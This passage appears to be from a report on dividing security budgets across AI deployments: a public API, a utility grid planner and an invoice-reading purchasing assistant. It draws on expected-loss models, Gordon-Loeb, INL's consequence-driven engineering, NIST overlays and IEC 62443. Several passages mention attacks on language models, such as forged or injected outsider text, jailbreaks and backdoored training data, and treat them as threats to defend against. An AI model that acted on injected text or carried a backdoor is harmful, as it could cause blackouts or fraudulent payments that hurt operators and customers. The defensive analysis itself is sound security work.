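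Forty-eight hours may not be enough. Hinton (2026) reports in *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?* that 31% of ransomware incidents in the survey stopped a facility or system for eight to 30 days, and another 11% for one to three months. Only 29% of organisations tested their recovery plans at least once a year, and 16% had never tested them. Seven security vendors sponsored the survey, and several sell monitoring tools, though it's hard to see how that would affect the answers about manual operation.

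Drills often leave out the people who run the plant. Executives said that office IT security staff had to take part in 83% of exercises, but plant managers and front-line operators in only 58%. A drill for the planner should include the engineers on shift. It should sometimes leave out the most experienced one, because 68% of practitioners said that losing one or two key people would delay their response or put it at serious risk.

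Drills can also measure d, the chance that staff notice a failed attack. Over several months, the utility could send the planner 20 harmless forged requests, with somebody ready to withdraw any that it accepts. If staff notice four, the best estimate of d is 0.2, with a 95% interval from about 0.06 to 0.44. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the attacker's overall chance under the campaign formula is then between 4% and 26%. That range is wide, but it's better than a guess. The utility can also add logging where forged requests went unnoticed.

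### Signs that the programme is failing

Testing that never finds a flaw is the clearest warning that the testing is inadequate, because nearly every serious search described so far has found something. The utility can check its testers by planting flaws in a test copy of the system. If the testers find six of ten planted flaws and nine real ones, there are probably about 15 real flaws, including six they missed. This estimate assumes that planted flaws are as hard to find as real ones. They are usually easier, so the true number is likely to be higher.

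Other signs appear in the records. The same flaw may return every year under a slightly different description, or the team may close reports without repeating the attack on the repaired planner. The test attacks may stay the same while attackers get better models. Managers may postpone an update without setting a date, or keep a rollback copy that nobody has started since it was made.

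## Dividing a security budget between the defences

Testing usually finds more weaknesses than an owner can afford to fix at once. One way to choose between them is to identify which factor each defence lowers in the expected annual loss, N × P × h, where N is the number of campaigns a year, P is the chance that a campaign succeeds and h is the loss per success.

### Which factor each defence lowers

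Suppose, with new invented figures, that a public API faces 1,000 campaigns a year, 10% succeed, and each success costs $50,000. The expected loss is $5 million a year. A planner faces two campaigns a year, also with a 10% chance of success, but each success costs $500 million. Its expected loss is $100 million a year.

| Defence | Factor it lowers | Yearly saving for the API | Yearly saving for the planner |
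| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Better resistance, which halves the success rate | P | $2.5 million | $50 million |
| Bans that remove 60% of campaigns | N | $3 million | Nothing |
| Interlocks that remove 90% of the loss | h | No equivalent | $90 million |

Account bans don't protect the planner because its attackers have no customer accounts. The API has no equivalent of an interlock because the harm happens off the platform, where the provider can't control what an attacker does with an answer.

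Owners cannot add these savings together, because the factors multiply. Separately, the API's two defences save $2.5 million and $3 million, which total more than the $5 million loss. Together they save $4 million and leave a loss of $1 million. Once interlocks have cut the planner's loss to $10 million, halving the success rate saves only $5 million. If that improvement costs $8 million a year, it is well worth buying without the interlocks but costs more than it saves once they are in place. Owners should therefore recalculate the remaining loss after each purchase.

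The same spending can also make attacks both less likely to succeed and less likely to happen. *Analyzing Investment Incentives under METI’s New Rating System via a Stepwise Extension* (Kanai and Matsuura, 2026) models this case. In this model, if the spending does little to deter attackers, it is best to concentrate it on moderately vulnerable systems. Heavy spending on very vulnerable systems makes sense only when it deters attackers well.

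### When the ranking changes

For a single system, which of these defences saves most depends on the percentage of the loss each one prevents, not on the size of the loss. If the planner faced 20 campaigns a year, every saving would be ten times larger and the interlocks would still save most. At the API, bans save more than better resistance only if they remove over half of all campaigns, which they no longer do if more than one in six banned attackers returns under a new name. The planner's interlocks no longer save most if more than 44% of the loss comes from attacks that fool the interlocks too, for instance through a shared meter.

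The size of the loss affects whether a defence is worth its price. If the interlocks cost $3 million a year, they are worth buying as long as an unprotected planner would suffer at least one successful attack every 150 years. The figures above imply one every five years, so the purchase would still be sound if that estimate were 30 times too high. There is less room for error with the API. Halving the success rate of attacks on it for $1 million a year looks well worth the money at the estimated rate, but would save only about $360,000 if the true rate were a seventh of that. Anterola and colleagues found a gap of that size between their calculated and measured success rates, though the measured rates were higher.

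The least certain input for the API is the cost of its worst case. Suppose one successful attack in 10,000 helps somebody cause a $10 billion disaster. With 100 successes a year, such a disaster would happen about once a century but add $100 million to the expected annual loss. The API would then be a bigger risk than the planner. A filter that stopped 90% of these attacks and nothing else would save $90 million a year, far more than bans on ordinary criminals would. The provider could not tell from its own records whether the assumed rate was right, since five years without a disaster would show only that disasters happen less than about 0.6 times a year.

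### How much to spend in total

In 2002, Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb proposed a model that has become a standard reference in the economics of security. An attack succeeds with probability v and costs L, so the expected loss is vL. Spending an amount z lowers the probability, but with diminishing returns. The simplest version assumes that each extra dollar removes the same proportion of the remaining risk, so that the expected loss falls to vL·e^(−kz), where k measures how effective the spending is. The owner should stop when the last dollar saves exactly one dollar:

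k · vL · e^(−kz) = 1

Solving for z gives z = ln(k·vL)/k. Dividing by vL, and writing x for k·vL, gives the best budget as a share of the expected loss:

z/vL = ln(x)/x

This share is largest when x = e (about 2.718), where it equals 1/e, or about 37%. Under these assumptions, an owner should never spend more than 37% of the expected loss, however effective the available defences are.

The 37% is an upper limit, and the best budget is often well below it. The table applies the formula to the planner's expected loss of $100 million.

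| Cost of halving the remaining risk | Best yearly budget | Expected loss that remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1 million | $6 million | $1.4 million |
| $10 million | $28 million | $14 million |
| $70 million | Nothing | $100 million |

A utility that automatically budgeted $37 million would overspend in all three cases.

The 37% ceiling can also be too low. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson constructed examples that satisfy all of Gordon and Loeb's original conditions but justify spending up to 50% of the expected loss. Relaxing one technical condition pushed the figure close to 100%. In these examples, a fixed sum removes all or nearly all of the risk, and each extra dollar removes a growing share of the risk that remains. A $95 million rebuild that would steadily eliminate a $100 million loss is worth finishing. Mathematicians have extended the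 37% limit to many other cases, according to *Investing in Cybersecurity*, and it holds whenever the share of remaining risk removed by each extra dollar never grows. The limit may not apply to interlocks, because a half-installed one stops nothing.

Gordon, Loeb and Lei Zhou recently restated the 37% limit for attacks that use AI. The University of Maryland's *Smith Researchers Produce New Framework for Smarter Cybersecurity Budgeting* (2026) qualifies the limit with "generally" and lists difficulties including extreme uncertainty about the chance of a breach, catastrophic losses that are hard to quantify, and costs that fall on other people.

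The last of these matters a great deal for both deployments. Suppose the utility bears only $100 million of the loss from a $500 million blackout, and its customers bear the rest. Its own expected loss is $20 million a year, which caps its budget at about $7.4 million. It would refuse to buy interlocks that cost $25 million a year, because they would save it only $18 million, even though they would save the utility and its customers $90 million in total. An API provider has even less financial reason to prevent harm to people who have never used its product. Gordon and his co-authors recommend counting these outside costs, but a regulator or a court may have to make a company do so.

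Averages are also a poor guide to a loss that would bankrupt the organisation. A utility worth $300 million can't pay for a $500 million blackout by setting aside $100 million a year if the blackout happens in the first year. And because its owners can lose no more than $300 million, they have little financial reason to limit damage beyond that amount.

### Starting from what must never happen

Idaho National Laboratory's *Consequence-Driven Cyber-Informed Engineering* describes a method that largely ignores probability. The method assumes that if a skilled and determined attacker targets a critical system, the network "can and will be penetrated". In the formula, this means setting P to 1, leaving out N, and comparing only h.

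*CCE Phase 1* (Freeman, Johnson and St. Michel, 2020) sets out four phases. In the first, a team of engineers and security staff lists events that would do unacceptable damage, such as an outage that costs over $1 million to repair. The list includes events that have happened by accident, but the team removes any that an attacker could not cause through computers. In the second phase, the team maps the systems behind the worst events, and in the third it works out what an attacker would have to know and do to cause them. In the fourth, engineers try to make the physical damage impossible. If they can't, the team uses its findings from the third phase to watch for signs of an attack.

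The team ranks events by scoring each 0, 1, 3 or 5 on six criteria and multiplying the scores by weights. Freeman and colleagues give the example of a new power plant that lost its control system when the power failed. Neither the auxiliary nor the emergency oil pump started, and the steam turbine slowed to a stop without oil. Repairs cost $12 million, and lost income came to $30 million.

| Criterion | Weight | Score | Points |
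| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Area affected | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Length of outage | 3 | 5 | 15 |
| Spread across systems | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Confidence in the restored system | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Safety | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Cost | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | | 38 out of 70 (54%) |

The cause was an accident, but an attacker who could disable both pumps might do the same damage. One remedy would be a backup pump that starts without the control system.

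The weights need to be chosen carefully. With those in the example, an event that killed several people but scored zero on everything else would get 10 points out of 70, or 14%, far below the damaged turbine. Freeman and colleagues tell organisations to adjust the weights to their own priorities. An outcome that must never happen probably shouldn't be ranked by points at all.

In *Consequence and INL's CCE* (2021), Dale Peterson likes much of the method but is disappointed that it is not primarily about reducing consequences. If attackers will get in whatever the owner does, limiting the damage is the obvious place to spend the money.

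For the planner, the method leads to interlocks. The team would assume that an attacker already controls the planner and knows the grid, then ask which schedules could destroy a transformer that takes a year to replace. Better detection of injected text would count for nothing, because the team has assumed that the attacker is already past it. This is a useful correction for a utility that has persuaded itself that N is low. But the method provides no rule for when to stop spending, and it undervalues cheap measures against more ordinary attacks. The utility could sensibly use it for the few outcomes that the utility or its city could not recover from, and divide the rest of the budget according to expected loss.

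A public provider can do something similar by assuming that an attacker has passed its vetting and jailbroken the model. Its remaining options are then to leave the most dangerous material out of the training data or to keep the ability off the public API.

### A company agent between the two

Many organisations will be buying defences for a system that doesn't closely resemble either example. A purchasing assistant, for instance, might have a dozen users, all employees, and read emails and invoices from thousands of suppliers to prepare payments. If it faces 200 attack campaigns a year, 10% succeed, and each success costs $200,000, the expected loss is $4 million a year.

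Banning users would not stop the attackers, because they are the people sending the invoices and could get around a block with a new email address. Requiring a person to separately approve any payment above $20,000 could cut the loss per successful attack by 90%. Attackers would probably respond with many small invoices, so the company would also need a daily limit. It would have to enforce both limits outside the model, since RAND lists internal tools that trust a model's commands among the common ways such systems fail.

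The ratings below are judgements about how much of each system's expected loss an investment could remove, before counting its price.

| Investment | Public API | Utility planner | Purchasing assistant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal training and filters for harmful requests | High: strangers can ask for anything | Low: vetted staff have no reason to jailbreak it | Low: it has few users, all employees |
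| Vetting customers, monitoring accounts and bans | High, if banned attackers can't easily return | Low: outsiders can attack without an account | Low: the attackers are senders, not users |
| Secure logins | Medium: a stolen key usually harms one customer | High: one stolen login may be enough to alter a schedule | Medium: payment limits also apply to a thief |
| Keeping outside text away from decisions | Medium: it matters when customers build agents | High: outsiders write outage requests | High: outsiders write most of what it reads |
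| Checking data against an independent source | Low: the provider can't check most of what users send | High: secured meters expose false readings | High: purchase orders expose false invoices |
| Interlocks and limits on actions | Low: the harm happens off the platform | High: they work even if the planner is compromised | High: they cap the loss from each success |
| Protecting the weights | High: a thief can remove the safeguards | Medium: a thief gets a copy to practise on | Low: the supplier holds them |
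| Checking training data and suppliers | Medium: a backdoor could reach every customer, but jailbreaks are easier | High: tampering can become most of the remaining risk | Medium: payment limits also contain a backdoor |
| Limiting the search and checking its scores | Low: most requests involve no such search | High: the search finds errors without an attacker | Low: it does not compare thousands of plans |
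| Hired red teams | Medium: the public finds many flaws, but only after release | High: hardly anyone else will test it | Medium: the supplier tests the model but not the company's connections |
| Rapid updates | High: attackers share what works | Medium: closing a channel is often safer | Medium: limits can hold while the company waits |

The assistant has about as few users as the planner, but its attackers are as easy to find as the API's. The ratings would change if the company let suppliers chat with the assistant directly, because the assistant would then have untrusted users and need some of the API's defences.

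### Official schemes that vary controls by use

Two official schemes now adjust security requirements to how an organisation uses a system. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53. An overlay selects and adapts these controls for a particular kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five planned AI uses: generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. The project had "AI Systems" in its name until October 2026, when NIST changed it to comply with an executive order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

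In an outline of the overlay for predictive AI, NIST (2026) contrasts predicting equipment failures from an organisation's own sensor data with screening job applicants' CVs, which strangers write. This resembles the difference between the planner's meters and the assistant's invoices. NIST is considering controls that include accepting inputs only from trusted sources in approved formats, dividing a system into separate parts, and using fail-safe procedures.

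The outline is a discussion draft, and NIST plans to finish the series in 2027. The outline also assumes that a security failure would have a moderate impact, which seems too low for a planner that could black out a city. No single overlay fits the planner well, because it combines a language model with forecasting and may act as an agent. NIST allows organisations to combine overlays, so the utility could start with several and add stricter controls.

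IEC 62443, an international series of standards for industrial control systems, sets requirements according to the attacker a system should withstand. ISAGCA's *Security of Industrial Automation and Control Systems* defines four security levels, which are separate from RAND's levels for model weights.

| Level | Attacker | Resources | Skills |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Causes a breach casually or by accident | Not specified | Not specified |
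| 2 | Uses simple means, with little motivation | Low | General |
| 3 | Uses sophisticated means, with moderate motivation | Moderate | Specific to industrial systems |
| 4 | Uses sophisticated means, with high motivation | Extended | Specific to industrial systems |

An owner divides the plant into zones, which are groups of equipment with similar security needs, and sets a target security level for each zone and for the connections between zones. The target, the level a product can support and the level the finished installation achieves can all differ, so a supplier's certificate for level 3 does not prove that the utility has reached level 3.

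A zone can also need more protection in some respects than in others. IEC expresses a zone's level as a list of seven numbers, such as (3, 3, 3, 1, 2, 1, 3), one for each type of requirement. The fourth number covers confidentiality. The utility might set it low for an interlock, which holds few secrets, and high for the planner's database, which contains a map of the grid. The third number covers integrity and would need to be high for both zones. If old equipment can't meet a requirement, the owner may compensate with another safeguard.

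The standards also limit what security measures may do. According to ISAGCA, access controls must not prevent essential functions from operating, and safety equipment must still work when the network is flooded with traffic. A login system that locked an engineer out during an emergency would break the first rule.

PERA's *What are Cyber Security Levels (SLs)* points out that security levels based on attackers make it hard to compare a cyber risk with the other risks a company pays to prevent, and that many companies use levels based on consequences instead. A utility could use both, taking the attacker from IEC 62443 and the loss from its own estimate of h.

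Any scheme with fixed levels can also encourage buyers to stop at the lowest one that satisfies their customers. Kanai and Matsuura modelled this for a planned Japanese system that will rate companies' security from three to five stars. In their simulations, generous subsidies for reaching three stars could weaken the incentive to go on to four. The utility can avoid adding to this problem by stating in its supplier contracts which level it needs for each zone, rather than asking only for a certificate.
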